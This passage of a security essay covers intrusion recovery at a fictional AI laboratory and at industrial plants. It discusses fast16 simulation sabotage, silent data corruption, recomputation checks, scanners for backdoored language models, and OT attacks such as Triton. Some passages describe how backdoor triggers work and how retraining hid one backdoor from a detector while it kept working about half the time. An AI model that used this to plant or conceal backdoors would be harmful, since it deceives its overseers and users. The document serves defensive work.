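Cleaning the isolated machines leaves the route into them open. In a case like Highland, the owner has to remove the intruders from the outer servers and cut the chain of connections, preferably at the same time. In its earlier investigation of Velvet Ant, Sygnia found that the group had returned repeatedly through dormant tools on unmonitored systems.

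A lack of visible activity after a clean-up is weak evidence that the intruder is gone. When Singapore's defenders closed off access points and changed login credentials, UNC3886 lay low. The defenders added monitoring to detect any attempt to return. An owner should do the same and search for intruders again some months later, when a waiting intruder might have become active.

### What an AI laboratory can keep

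An AI laboratory has to decide which of its models and data it can still use. This depends mainly on the earliest date the intruder could have been inside. The oldest trace shows only that the intruder had arrived by then, so the laboratory should allow for an earlier entry.

| Item | Keep it if | Otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Finished weights | Their hash matches one recorded before the intrusion and stored out of reach | Restore a copy that matches, or retrain |
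| Checkpoint from training | It predates the intrusion and matches a hash stored out of reach | Go back to an earlier checkpoint |
| Data from outside | It matches the dated copy of the original delivery | Reload it from that copy |
| Data produced inside | It predates the intrusion and has a matching offline copy | Produce it again |
| Passwords and keys | The intruder could neither read nor use them | Replace them after removing the intruder |
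| Software and firmware | They match the makers' copies | Rebuild the machine or replace the part |

A matching hash rules out only later changes, so one that the laboratory computed on a compromised machine does not help.

An intruder who could not copy a signing key out of secure hardware may still have used it, so the laboratory should distrust everything the key signed during the intrusion. If an intruder may have extracted the identity key that a manufacturer builds into an accelerator, the laboratory has to replace the accelerator, because it cannot replace the key.

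Old firmware can complicate a rebuild. NVIDIA's *Secure AI Compatibility Matrix* states that Hopper systems using its security features with firmware version 1.8.0 or later cannot go back to version 1.7.1 or earlier. This probably helps security by stopping an intruder from reinstalling a version with known flaws. But a laboratory that kept clean copies of only the older firmware could not use them to recover these systems.

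Whether to retrain depends on when the intruder arrived. If the intruder certainly arrived after training ended, the laboratory can restore the finished weights from a trusted copy. If the intruder arrived during training, the laboratory can resume from a checkpoint saved before then. Even an intruder who had time to change only a little of the data may have compromised the model, because a few hundred poisoned documents were enough in some experiments.

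Suppose the fictional laboratory's model took 100 days to train and cost $80 million, or $800,000 a day. A hunt on day 60 found nothing. On day 400, staff discover altered login software, and the earliest trace in the stored logs dates from day 75. Resuming from the day-60 checkpoint would require repeating 40 days of training, at a cost of $32 million.

That checkpoint is less safe than it looks, because the intruder probably arrived before the hunt. The hunt found nothing, which left a 4.3 per cent chance that an intruder was already inside. Among 1,000 such laboratories, about 43 would already have had an intruder, and about 10 more would have gained one in the next 15 days if the chance of a new arrival in that time was 1 per cent. The director now knows that an intruder was inside by day 75, which puts the laboratory among these 53, so the chance that the intruder arrived before the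 hunt is about four in five. The lack of earlier traces in the logs lowers this chance somewhat, but altered login software may not leave any.

Retraining from scratch with the original method would cost $80 million. However, if the computing needed to match a model still halves every eight months, an equivalent model would cost about $34 million now, ten months after training ended. In that case, the director can start again on rebuilt machines, with data from the original discs, for about the same price as resuming from a doubtful checkpoint.

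Neither choice recovers what the intruder has already taken. If the outbound limit of 100 bytes a second held for all 400 days, at most about 3.5 gigabytes left through the two monitored links, which is within the director's limit for the weights. But 3.5 gigabytes is enough to include every key and design document on the cluster, so the director has to assume the intruder has them.

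## Checking that models and results have not been altered

An intruder may want to change a laboratory's results rather than steal them. The best-documented case is fast16, a program from about 2005 that corrupted engineering simulations. It changed the simulation software only in memory, as the computer read it from disk, and left the file on the disk unchanged. Staff who started the machine from a trusted disc and compared that file with the maker's copy would have found no difference. To catch fast16, they would have had to notice a file that did not belong on the machine, such as the driver (a low-level system program) that fast16 installed.

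### How fast16 corrupted simulations

The first public analysis, SentinelLABS's *fast16* (April 2026), describes 101 rules that the driver used to recognise and alter particular sequences of instructions. The researchers searched a large collection of software from the period and found fewer than ten files that matched two or more of the rules. Their best candidates for the intended targets were three engineering programs, including LS-DYNA, which simulates crashes and explosions.

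The researchers could see that one inserted block of code changed the results of a calculation, but not what the calculation was for. According to Reversemode's *Inside Fast16's Physics Sabotage Engine* (2026), the block leaves small values alone, reduces larger ones linearly and replaces the largest with a fixed value. The analyst guessed that the values described the strength of a material, and doubted that anyone would ever identify the process. The settings included 19.0, which in hindsight was probably the ordinary density of uranium in grams per cubic centimetre.

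The security company Symantec identified the process in May. Symantec's *Fast16* confirms two target programs, LS-DYNA and the similar AUTODYN, and gives the conditions that triggered the tampering. In LS-DYNA, the user had to choose one of three mathematical models for high explosives. A certain value in the simulation then had to reach five times its starting level, and the density of the simulated material had to reach 30 grams per cubic centimetre. According to Symantec, uranium gets that dense only under the shock of an implosion device. A car crash simulation on the same computer would not have met these conditions, so its results would have been correct.

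Once triggered, the code reduced the calculated stress in the material linearly as density rose, so that the result would be 1 per cent of the true value at a density of 60. At 33, the density in Symantec's test, the result would still be about 90 per cent of the true value.

fast16 also copied itself to other Windows machines on the same network, through shared folders with weak administrator passwords. Engineers who doubted a result and repeated the run on the next computer would therefore have got the same wrong answer, and probably trusted it more. SentinelLABS points out that a calculation on a truly separate system would have exposed the sabotage.

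### What investigators know and what they infer

The target programs, trigger conditions and method of spreading are well established because they come from the code, and other analysts can check them. The date is also fairly reliable. Both main components carry timestamps from the summer of 2005, and although someone could have forged these, there was no obvious reason to.

A leaked list suggests that the NSA or an ally made fast16, but no government has said so. The list was among the stolen NSA tools that a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published in 2017. It covered other parties' drivers that NSA operators might come across, with a note for fast16 that there was nothing to see and that they should carry on.

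The victim's identity is also an inference. Zetter Zero Day's *Experts Confirm the Fast16 Malware Was Sabotaging Nuclear Weapons Tests* reports that nuclear experts are certain the target was Iran. The expert it quotes, the physicist David Albright, thinks the timing, the focus on uranium and the access the attackers needed point to Iran, but he cannot exclude North Korea or possibly Syria.

The effect of the alteration is the least understood part of the attack. Albright thinks engineers would have seen too little pressure in the uranium core, concluded that a sound design had failed and wasted time correcting it. But in Symantec's test, the altered program showed the material compressing more than it should have, which might make a bad design look good. Symantec leaves both possibilities open.

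The engineers may have noticed something wrong. Albright thinks an error of 1 to 5 per cent would not have looked unusual, but on Symantec's line the error passes 5 per cent at a density of only 31.5. The code also covers up to ten versions of the simulation software, and the code's makers seem to have added support for an older version after a newer one. Symantec suggests that the users had gone back to the older version because of odd results, which would mean they blamed the software and did not find the cause.

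### Why AI work is exposed to the same attack

People run large simulations and train AI models because they do not know the answer in advance. When training ends, nobody has a correct set of weights to compare with the result. Two training runs that nobody has tampered with also produce different weights if they start from different random numbers or process the data in a different order, so a small alteration does not stand out.

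Faulty hardware shows how easily such errors can go unnoticed. A chip sometimes gives a wrong result without any error message, which engineers call silent data corruption. In *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training*, Ma, Pei and colleagues (2025) studied 15 machines that a cloud company had withdrawn for this reason, training the same model on each of them and on a sound machine with identical data and settings. The loss, which measures a model's prediction errors and is what engineers usually watch during training, was nearly identical on all the machines, but the weights on the faulty ones drifted away from the correct values.

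The team also fine-tuned an existing model to answer multiple-choice questions. In one test, reordering the training examples on a healthy machine changed 6.7 per cent of the answers, and the faults on most of the faulty machines changed no more than that. But on one faulty machine, the loss jumped near the end of training, and the finished model got every question wrong.

Accidental hardware faults are common enough that sabotage could be mistaken for one. Ma and colleagues cite Meta, which attributed six interruptions in 54 days of training to silent data corruption, and Google, which estimated one such event every week or two while training its Gemini models. Staff who see a wrong result may well replace the chip without investigating further.

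Some newer defences watch the training process for signs of corruption. *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (2026) proposes one that flags updates associated with a jump in the loss or an invalid number, then recomputes the latest step, and tests it with simulated faults. This is sensible against accidents, but a saboteur would choose errors too small to make the loss jump. *LLM-PRISM* (2026) found that the loss often looks normal even when a permanent fault is corrupting the training. A jump also doesn't show how much harm a fault has done. In *TrainSDC* (2026), the faults that caused the largest changes in loss faded sooner than others that did more lasting damage.

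### Hashes, repeat runs and recomputation

Comparing hashes of the weights is the easiest check, and it works across different machines because copying a file involves no rounding. However, converting the weights to another number format changes the hash, so staff need to repeat the conversion on a second machine and record the new hash. The check also does not detect changes made to the weights in memory after the machine has loaded them.

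To check the training itself, staff have to repeat some of it, and rounding can make the results differ from the original. Suppose a computer keeps only three digits. If it adds 0.4 to 100, it rounds the result back to 100, and adding another 0.4 still leaves 100. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and adding that to 100 gives 100.8, which rounds to 101. AI chips add many numbers in parallel, and the order can vary from one run to the next.

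Fixing the order of calculations makes a run repeatable. Ma and colleagues did this with the compiler, the program that turns a model's code into instructions for the chip. All their sound machines then gave exactly the same results, so any difference on another machine had to come from a fault. To do the same, an owner also has to record the software versions, the order of the data and the random seed. But repeating a run on the same machine catches only errors that come and go, so it would have missed fast16, which would have made the same change every time.

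The second machine should therefore have its own administrators, passwords and installation discs, and no network link to the cluster. If it has the same kind of chip and the same software, the results should match exactly, so even a tiny alteration will show. But a flaw built into that chip or compiler would affect both machines. A different make of chip avoids this problem but rounds differently, so staff have to accept any result within a tolerance, and an attacker can make alterations small enough to stay within it.

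When two machines carry out the same long training run, rounding differences accumulate until their weights no longer resemble each other. Staff can avoid this by starting both machines from the same checkpoint and comparing a single step. It is probably best to make most comparisons on identical chips and a few on a different make. The second machine holds a copy of the weights, so it needs the same protection as the cluster.

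Ma and colleagues suggest a version that needs less computing and runs inside the cluster. At each step, a spare group of chips repeats the work of a different group. If a cluster had 100 groups, for example, this would add about 1 per cent to the computing. It should find faulty chips, but sabotage software that had spread through the cluster would corrupt the spare group as well. Ma and colleagues also tried adding checksums to the calculations, which would avoid most of the repeated work, but the checksums did not detect the faults reliably.

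In a known-answer test, a machine runs a job whose correct result staff already know. The cloud company in the study runs a small training job on its machines and compares the output with stored values. Those values are valid only for the same chip and software, so after an update staff must either recompute them on a machine they trust or accept differences within a set limit.

Known-answer tests can miss a fault that appears later. Some of the 15 machines passed these tests at first, and one made no errors until step 450 of a training run. Frequent checking can also suppress a fault. Another machine made errors at every step when the researchers compared results once per step, but rarely when they compared every part of the calculation, probably because the constant pauses left its chips less busy.

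A saboteur can design an attack that passes a test. Any standard crash simulation would have given correct results on a computer infected with fast16. A useful test has to resemble the work an attacker would most want to spoil, and staff should change it often.

### How many results to recompute

Recomputing everything would double the cost, so most owners can check only a sample. If an error affects a share *f* of all runs and staff recompute *n* runs chosen at random, the chance that the sample includes at least one bad run is

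1 − (1 − *f*)^*n*

Each run has a 1 − *f* chance of being good, so the chance that all *n* checked runs are good is (1 − *f*)ⁿ.

| Share of runs with the error | Chance that 300 checks find it | Checks needed for a 95 per cent chance |
|---|---|---|
| 10 per cent | Almost 100 per cent | 29 |
| 1 per cent | 95 per cent | 299 |
| 0.1 per cent | 26 per cent | About 3,000 |
| 0.01 per cent | 3 per cent | About 30,000 |

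The formula assumes that a comparison always reveals the error. If half of the errors fall within the tolerance for a different chip, the 95 per cent drops to 78 per cent. The formula also assumes that the saboteur cannot tell which runs staff will check, so staff should choose them after the runs have finished.

Random sampling would have been a poor defence against fast16, which acted only in full-scale simulations of an explosion. Suppose the fictional laboratory's cluster completes 10,000 jobs a month and sabotage software alters one of them. A check of 300 random jobs has a 3 per cent chance of including it. But a saboteur who chose such a narrow trigger presumably aimed it at an important job. If staff also recompute the 20 jobs behind the month's main decisions, they will find the altered job if it is among them. They would then be checking 320 jobs, or 3.2 per cent of the month's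 total, although the 20 important ones probably take more computing than the rest.

### Finding hidden behaviour in a finished model

Recomputation cannot find a backdoor that poisoned training data has put into a model, because the backdoor is in the weights and every uncompromised machine reproduces its behaviour. Random testing is also very unlikely to find it if the trigger is arbitrary. A trigger of three tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000 could be any of 10^15 sequences, so a million random attempts would have about a one-in-a-billion chance of including the right one.

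*Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) summarises a US intelligence research programme on backdoors in AI models that began in 2020. Its teams used two main methods. The first was to look for statistical oddities in a model's weights, which is fast but works much less well on large models than on small ones. The second was to work backwards to find an input that triggers the backdoor. This takes far more computing and was arguably more successful, but the report describes large language models as an unsolved problem.

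BAIT, a scanner for language models, searches for a backdoor's harmful answer instead of its trigger. *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning* (2026) explains that BAIT tries every token in the vocabulary as the start of the model's answer to several unrelated prompts. The answers normally differ, but if the token begins a backdoor's fixed answer, the model completes that answer every time. If a backdoor makes the model plant a different flaw in each program it writes, there is no fixed answer for BAIT to find.

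Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes a scanner that looks for backdoor triggers in text the model has memorized. When prompted with the special markers that normally open a chat, a backdoored model tends to repeat pieces of its poisoned training data, sometimes including the trigger. The scanner picks out suspicious phrases and tries each one. A real trigger draws the model's attention away from the rest of the prompt and makes its answer far more predictable.

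Microsoft also found that part of a trigger is often enough to activate a backdoor, and that in some models a single token is enough. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that words other than the planted trigger can also activate one. These findings make the defender's search much easier. If any one of the three tokens in the earlier example were enough, the defender would find it by trying each of the 100,000 tokens alone.

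*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that Microsoft's scanner identified 36 of 41 poisoned models whose backdoors produced a fixed answer, and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. It also recovered a working trigger for most of the six models that wrote insecure code when triggered. Thirteen clean models are too few to estimate the false alarm rate reliably, since a scanner that wrongly flagged one clean model in five would still flag none of the 13 about 5 per cent of the time. The largest model tested had 14 billion parameters, and the fictional laboratory's model is about 70 times that size.

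In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) compare a suspect model with a public one they assume is clean. They train the clean model on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts until its activations, the numbers it computes internally while processing a prompt, match the suspect's. Ordinary prompts almost never contain the trigger for a hidden behaviour, so the clean model learns only the suspect's normal behaviour. They then give both models new prompts and look for those where the activations differ most.

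They tested this with 518 groups of prompts on various subjects. On all eight models with backdoors, the groups related to the trigger ranked well above chance. One of these models quoted the villain Voldemort whenever a user claimed to be obsessed with Harry Potter. The group of prompts that merely mentioned Harry Potter ranked first of the 518, so an auditor could have guessed the subject without knowing the trigger.

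The method was much weaker at finding political censorship in a Chinese model, DeepSeek, where no relevant group ranked in the top ten. It also helps little when the trigger is an arbitrary string of characters, because no ordinary prompt resembles one. The models had only 7 to 9 billion parameters, and the researchers had deliberately placed a few groups close to the triggers. The laboratory would also need a clean model similar enough to its own, which it may not have.

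Haselhorst and colleagues then acted as the attacker and retrained the model with the Harry Potter backdoor so that its internals looked more like the clean model's. They conclude that hiding the backdoor ruins it, which may be too optimistic. In one version, the backdoor still worked on 48 per cent of triggers, while the Harry Potter group fell from first place to 31st. A state could easily accept a backdoor that works half the time, and an auditor who read only the top ten groups would miss it. The hidden version also activated in 8 per cent of cases where it should not have, which might give it away in use.

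They also found only weak signs that one of their own backdoored models had memorised its poisoned data. Microsoft's scanner relies on this memorisation, so the two methods can fail on different models, and an owner has good reason to run both.

Some studies report nearly perfect detection, but often on an easier task. *LLM Forensics* (2026) reports distinguishing prompts with and without a trigger almost without error in models of 1 and 8 billion parameters, but the researchers already knew the trigger. *Detecting Sleeper Agents in Large Language Models via Semantic Drift Analysis* (2025) describes a test on one 8-billion-parameter model with 40 responses, half of them to prompts with a known trigger. A detector that misses about 14 per cent of triggered responses could still score perfectly on a sample of 20.

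Such detectors may be more useful as alarms while a model is running. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* cites simple probes of a model's activations that scored above 99 per cent at recognising when a backdoor was about to act, on a scale where guessing scores 50. Some of these probes worked without examples of the trigger. Researchers had built the tested models for the purpose, so a state's backdoor may be harder to recognise.

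An alarm does not prove sabotage, because Reese and colleagues found that models often develop similar weaknesses by accident, for instance by learning to associate cows with grass. They also consider removing a backdoor without damaging the model an unsolved problem, because nobody can be certain that all of it is gone. Specialised retraining has reduced the risk in some tests, but resuming training from a checkpoint that predates the poisoned data is safer.

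## Protecting plants that use AI

Owners who let AI influence physical equipment need safeguards that still work when the AI is wrong. A laboratory can recompute a result it doubts, but a bad command at a plant may burst a pipe or ruin a compressor before anyone questions it. An intruder could cause such a command by altering the model, feeding it false readings, or taking over the controller that carries out its instructions.

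### The control loop and where AI enters it

Plants use control loops to keep their equipment steady. A sensor takes a reading, such as the temperature of cooling water. A controller compares the reading with a target and sends a command to an actuator, a device such as a pump or valve that changes the physical process. The sensor measures the result and the loop repeats, often several times a second. An operator watches the readings on a screen, changes the targets and steps in when an alarm sounds. Many controllers are programmable logic controllers (PLCs), small industrial computers whose programs often also contain alarm and shutdown rules.

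An intruder gains more from an AI system the more directly its output reaches an actuator.

| Use of AI | Example | What an intruder gains by controlling it |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasting | Predicting tomorrow's water demand | Staff prepare too much or too little capacity |
| Fault detection | Noticing a worn bearing | Staff miss real faults or chase false alarms |
| Advice | Recommending a pump speed | A harmful command, if an operator accepts it |
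| Direct control | Setting the pump speed | A harmful command without anyone's agreement |

An intruder who takes over a fault detector does no damage by that alone, but could use it to hide damage caused in another way. Advice from an AI is safer than direct control only if operators check it, because an operator who accepts every recommendation has in effect given the AI direct control. CISA and its partners warn that operators who rely heavily on AI can lose their manual skills and pay less attention to the plant.

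Even read-only access to the AI's data helps an intruder. AI projects often gather readings from across a plant in one place, and the agencies point out that an attacker can use the collected data to plan a more precise attack.

### Poland, December 2025

On 29 December 2025, during snowstorms and freezing weather, intruders attacked at least 30 Polish wind and solar farms, a manufacturer and two combined heat and power plants. The *Energy Sector Incident Report* from CERT Polska, Poland's national computer emergency team, compares the attacks to arson because their only purpose was destruction.

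At each wind or solar farm, the remote-access gateway was exposed to the internet and let users log in without a second proof of identity. The intruders damaged the controllers that connect the farms to the grid operator, often using default passwords to get in. The farms kept generating electricity, but the operator could no longer monitor or control them remotely. At the larger heat plant, which supplies almost half a million customers, intruders had been active for months before they tried to wipe its computers. Security software blocked the attempt.

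The attack on the smaller plant, which heats the homes of 50,000 people, is the most relevant to isolated networks. The intruders stopped a steam turbine and a water treatment system by halting their controllers and locking them with a password. Operators reacted quickly enough that no customer lost heat.

CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* reports that the intruders entered this heat plant through a controller with a built-in modem on a private cellular network, and rules out direct entry from the internet. The grid operator used the private network to communicate with energy sites. The intruders entered it from a wind farm they had already broken into, found the heat plant's controller and logged in with its default password. The network allowed any connected device to contact any other, a setting CERT Polska found to be common in Poland.

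The FBI's *Malicious Cyber Actors Targeting Water and Wastewater Sector Internet-Facing Programmable Logic Controllers* (2026) lists private cellular networks among the ways to isolate a plant's modems. The advice is sound for a controller that anyone on the internet can reach, but a private network does not protect the controller from other devices on the same network. CERT Polska recommends that plants block connections between devices on a private network, and that they trust the network no more than the internet if they cannot check its security themselves.

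The heat plant's staff at first blamed contractors who were doing maintenance that day. Staff began repairs at about 7.30 a.m., but the intruders remained in the network until about 10.10. Resetting the controllers and reloading saved programs shortened the outage but erased the controllers' logs. A recovery plan should therefore start with cutting outside connections and copying the logs, if repairs can safely wait.

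According to The Hacker News (2026), CERT Polska attributed the activity to Static Tundra, a group linked to Russia's Federal Security Service, but ESET and Dragos attributed it to a different group with moderate confidence.

### Volt Typhoon in US utilities

Dragos uses the name Voltzite for a group that overlaps with the China-linked Volt Typhoon. According to Dragos' *Electric Year in Review Threats and Defensive Priorities Slide Presentation* (2026), the group exploited remote-access gateways to enter utilities' networks. It copied configuration files from engineers' workstations and studied operating data to learn which conditions make a process shut down.

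Volt Typhoon spent nearly a year in the operational technology (OT) network of the electricity and water utility in Littleton, Massachusetts, according to *Securing U.S. Critical Infrastructure against Evolving Cyber Threats*, an article from the Washington research institute CSIS. The intruders wanted operating procedures and the grid's layout, and weren't trying to cause an immediate blackout.

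Dragos found several state-aligned groups doing similar work in 2025. Dragos calls this control-loop mapping, which includes copying alarm files, according to Help Net Security's *OT teams are losing the time advantage against industrial threat actors*. A separate group, Sylvanite, breaks into networks and hands the access to Voltzite. SecurityBrief reports that Dragos came across Sylvanite while responding to incidents at US electric and water utilities.

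No one has reported physical damage from these intrusions, so their purpose is partly inferred. Information on shutdown conditions has some value to an ordinary spy but much more to a saboteur, who could use it to trigger a shutdown or to damage equipment without triggering one.

### CyberAv3ngers and safety logic

In late 2023 CyberAv3ngers, a group the US government ties to Iran's Revolutionary Guard, was defacing the screens of water utilities' controllers. *The Evolution of CyberAv3ngers Water and Wastewater Systems Targeting* (2026), by Unit 42, a research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes how the group has since moved to manipulating safety controls. The group targeted water, wastewater and energy organisations in the United States and Britain whose equipment was exposed to the internet.

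The FBI's *Iranian-Affiliated Cyber Actors Exploit Programmable Logic Controllers Across US Critical Infrastructure* (2026), which CISA and five other agencies co-wrote, confirms that intruders disabled critical shutdown and alarm logic, so equipment could enter an unsafe state without warning to operators. At one site, they left the controller's normal program working and added instructions that overrode its safe operating limits. The FBI document is the original evidence for the claim about safety logic. Unit 42 makes the same claim but cites CISA for it, according to IntelFusions' *CyberAv3ngers pre-positioned servers to hit water PLCs* (2026).

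The tampering is well supported, but it is less certain that CyberAv3ngers carried it out or that it affected a safety system. The agencies attribute it to a group affiliated with Iran and name CyberAv3ngers only in connection with similar earlier attacks. They describe changes to ordinary controllers and do not mention a separate safety system. In a few cases the activity disrupted operations and cost the victims money.

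Another wave of attacks on US water utilities began on 27 July 2026. In at least seven states, intruders changed the passwords and network addresses of exposed controllers, and the effects included flooding and loss of pressure. Officials have not publicly said who was responsible, so these attacks do not belong with the state-linked cases.

| Site | Connection the intruders used | Physical effect |
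|---|---|---|
| Polish wind and solar farms | Gateway exposed to the internet | Loss of remote control, but generation continued |
| Larger Polish heat plant | Gateway exposed to the internet | None |
| Smaller Polish heat plant | Private cellular network, with no direct internet exposure | Turbine and water treatment stopped for a short time |
| US utilities entered by Voltzite | Gateways exposed to the internet | None reported |
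| US sites with altered safety logic | Controllers exposed to the internet | Disruption in a few cases |

No site in the table had a true air gap, and only the smaller Polish plant was isolated even in the loose sense. Most of these owners could have blocked the route by taking a device off the internet, but the smaller Polish plant needed a map of its boundary that included another company's network.

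### What the December 2025 guidance asks for

CISA, Australia's cyber security centre and their partners have published voluntary guidance on AI in operational technology. Its four principles are that owners should understand AI and its risks, consider whether a particular use is justified, set up governance and testing, and build in oversight and ways to fail safely.

The agencies ask owners to consider established technology before AI. Their fictional example is a model that predicts generator failures 30 days in advance, with targets of 25 per cent less downtime and 15 per cent lower maintenance costs. False alarms must also be "rare", but the example gives no number, so an owner would have to choose one before anyone could test the requirement.

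The agencies would deny the AI lasting access to the plant, and they prefer the plant to send out only the readings or summaries that the AI needs. Data going to a business network should travel in one direction and pass through a storage area that the owner audits.

They want people involved in important decisions and advise caution with AI that controls equipment directly, because a problem can grow before operators notice it. They are firmest about large language models, which they say "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions". That seems right, since these models can produce false information that looks plausible.

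The plant must be able to fall back to ordinary automation or manual control. Owners should decide in advance how badly the AI has to perform before the plant switches.

Contracts should require vendors to disclose which AI features a product contains, what components those features use and where the models run. Vendors should also have to report any sign that the AI can give improper advice, and the contract should limit their use of the plant's data. The operator, not the vendor, should be able to switch AI features off.

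Owners can test some of these requirements much better than others.

| Requirement | Possible test | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| The AI has no lasting access to the plant | Try to reach plant machines from the AI system | Routes that the testers did not try |
| A person approves important actions | Try to send a command without approval, then give operators some wrong advice | Whether they would notice better-disguised advice |
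| The plant can run without the AI | Switch the AI off at full load | What happens if the AI keeps running but is wrong |
| The operator can disable AI features | Disable them and watch the device's traffic | Features that the vendor did not disclose |
| The vendor reports faults in its AI | None until a fault occurs | Whether the vendor will do so |
| Operators can understand the AI's decisions | No agreed test | Whether current methods are good enough for OT |

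Testing operators with wrong advice is worth the effort because they may approve recommendations without thinking, and the test lets the plant find this out before an intruder does. Suppose a supervisor inserts 20 harmful recommendations into a simulator over several weeks and operators accept six. The plant requires human approval, but that approval stopped only 70 per cent of the harmful commands.

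### Why the safety system must be separate

A safety instrumented system is a separate controller that shuts a plant down when conditions become dangerous, regardless of efficiency or production targets. For example, if the pressure in a vessel passes a fixed limit, the system closes a valve, whatever commands the main controller or its AI is sending.

In 2017 intruders attacked the safety controllers, the last layer of protection, at a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia. They reached the workstation that engineers used to program the controllers and installed malware, later named Triton, on the controllers. The controllers detected faults and shut the plant down in June and again in August. Nobody recognised the first shutdown as the result of an attack, and investigators found the malware only after the second. In 2020 the US Treasury sanctioned a Russian government research institute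 over the attack.

The safety system was separate equipment, but the intruders could reach it from the plant's network. Staff had also left a physical switch on the controllers in the position that allowed programming. The FBI now advises owners to keep such switches in the "run" position except during an update. Owners should check the program before turning the switch to "run", because otherwise they may lock in an intruder's changes.

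A short calculation shows why separation matters so much. Let *q* be the chance that a working safety system fails when the plant needs it, and *p* the chance that an intruder who has taken over the main controller can also disable the safety system. The chance that the protection fails during an attack is

*p* + (1 − *p*) × *q*

If *q* is 1 in 1,000, a figure invented for illustration, a completely separate system fails in 0.1 per cent of attacks. If *p* is 10 per cent, the system fails in about 10.1 per cent of attacks, roughly 100 times as often. A more reliable safety controller would then hardly help, because nearly all of the risk comes from the connection.

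To keep *p* low, the safety system needs its own sensors, shutdown valves or switches, and a programming laptop with accounts that staff use for nothing else. It may send its status to operators through a data diode but should accept no commands from the plant's network. The AI must not be able to change the shutdown limits or silence the system's alarms, even to prevent an unnecessary shutdown.

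Protective equipment can easily end up on the wrong network. At two sites in Poland, the intruders deleted essential files from protection relays, devices that detect electrical faults and disconnect the faulty section. They could do this because the relays were on the network they had entered and still had a default account.

A small water company may not be able to afford a full safety instrumented system. But a mechanical float switch that stops a pump when a tank is full costs little, and an intruder can't reprogram it.

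### How false readings mislead a sound model

The fictional laboratory's cooling plant shows how false readings could make a sound model do harm. As before, all the laboratory's figures are invented.

The cluster's 200 machines use 5 kilowatts each, and nearly all of that electricity turns into heat. Water enters the machines at 20°C and carries the heat away. The heat removed, in kilowatts, is

flow in litres a second × 4.19 × rise in temperature

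At 24 litres a second, the water warms by about 10 degrees as it removes 1,000 kilowatts of heat. When the cluster is less busy, the AI slows the pumps to keep the rise at 10 degrees.

An intruder now makes the temperature sensors report only 40 per cent of the true rise.

| | Normal | False reading begins | AI responds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heat from the cluster (kilowatts) | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
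| Flow (litres a second) | 24 | 24 | 9.6 |
| Reported rise (degrees) | 10 | 4 | 10 |
| True rise (degrees) | 10 | 10 | 25 |

The AI infers that the cluster is producing only 400 kilowatts, so it slows the pumps. The screen then shows water leaving at a safe 30°C, although its real temperature is about 45°C. Inspecting the model would reveal no fault, because its output was correct for the readings it received. An operator who looked only at the screen would also think nothing was wrong, as Stuxnet's makers intended when they showed operators normal readings.

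The standard defence is to compare the reading with something the intruder does not control. CISA and its partners suggest checking the AI's output against other sensors, including people's own senses. In this case the electricity meter is a good choice. It shows 1,000 kilowatts going into the cluster, but the cooling readings show only 400 coming out as heat, which leaves 600 unaccounted for. The meter must be on a separate system, or the intruder could falsify both readings.

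This check also limits how much a careful intruder can hide. If staff accept a 5 per cent difference to allow for measurement errors, the intruder can falsify the temperature by only about half a degree at normal flow, which is too little to cause much trouble.

The agencies recommend retraining models on new plant data to improve their accuracy, but an intruder who shifts the readings a little each week could gradually train a fault detector to treat the shift as normal. An owner can keep an older copy of the model, run it and the current model on the same readings, and investigate if their results begin to differ.

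Limits in the ordinary controller help even when nobody notices the false reading. The laboratory's director lets the AI choose a flow between 20 and 28 litres a second and sets the controller to reject anything else. At 20 litres a second, the water leaves at about 32°C instead of 45°C. These limits partly replace human approval, since nobody could approve every change of pump speed. However, they use more electricity when the cluster really is producing only 400 kilowatts. Pumping power rises with about the cube of the flow, so moving 20 litres a second takes roughly nine times as much power as moving 9.6.

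### How a cooling failure stops the computing

The agencies' definition of OT includes building management systems, so their guidance applies to a data centre's cooling as well as to a waterworks. In October 2023 a cooling failure at an Equinix data centre in Singapore interrupted services at two banks, DBS and Citibank, for much of a day. Equinix blamed a contractor who had mistakenly sent a signal to close valves during an upgrade. An intruder with access to the same controls could have sent that signal deliberately.

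The time available to respond depends on whether the chillers or the pumps fail. The laboratory's machines shut down automatically when the water leaving them reaches 45°C, 15 degrees above normal. If the chillers stop but the pumps keep running, the heat spreads through all 10,000 litres of water in the system, and 1,000 kilowatts of heat takes about ten and a half minutes to warm that much water by 15 degrees. If the pumps stop, the heat stays in the 100 litres inside the machines, and that water warms by 15 degrees in about six seconds.

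No operator can react in six seconds, so the director installs a flow switch, wired directly to the power supply, that cuts power to the machines when the water stops flowing. The switch uses no software and does not depend on the AI, the controller or the network.

Power equipment needs the same scrutiny. Batteries and generators have their own controllers, often with a network connection for the supplier. An intruder who cut power only to the cooling pumps would do more harm than one who cut power to the whole building, because the machines would keep producing heat.

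An automatic shutdown is annoying but tolerable. Staff can restart the cluster in a few hours, and if its work is saved every hour, a stop during training wastes at most about $33,000 of computing. Broken equipment is much more serious because, under the director's claim, the cluster can be down for no more than three days. Rebuilding the Israeli food producer's refrigeration system took most of a week. The laboratory therefore needs spare pumps, a spare controller and a tested connection for a rented chiller on site.

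The agencies' advice on data flow also suggests replacing the cooling AI's login on the management server with a one-way feed of workload figures from the server to the cooling plant.

### Testing manual operation and safe shutdown

According to the FBI, the damage from the July 2026 attacks on water utilities depended partly on whether staff could switch to manual operation. MeriTalk's *CISA Urges Water Utilities to Disconnect Exposed Systems* reports that some utilities had to run their equipment by hand for a sustained period. The FBI recommends routinely testing manual operation and backup systems.

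The laboratory starts with the least risky test. Staff first save all running jobs, then switch off the AI while the cluster is under full load and let the ordinary controller hold a fixed flow. They record the water temperature for a day, including the hottest hours. If the temperature stays within limits, the laboratory can run without the AI whenever the AI seems untrustworthy, though it will pay more for electricity.

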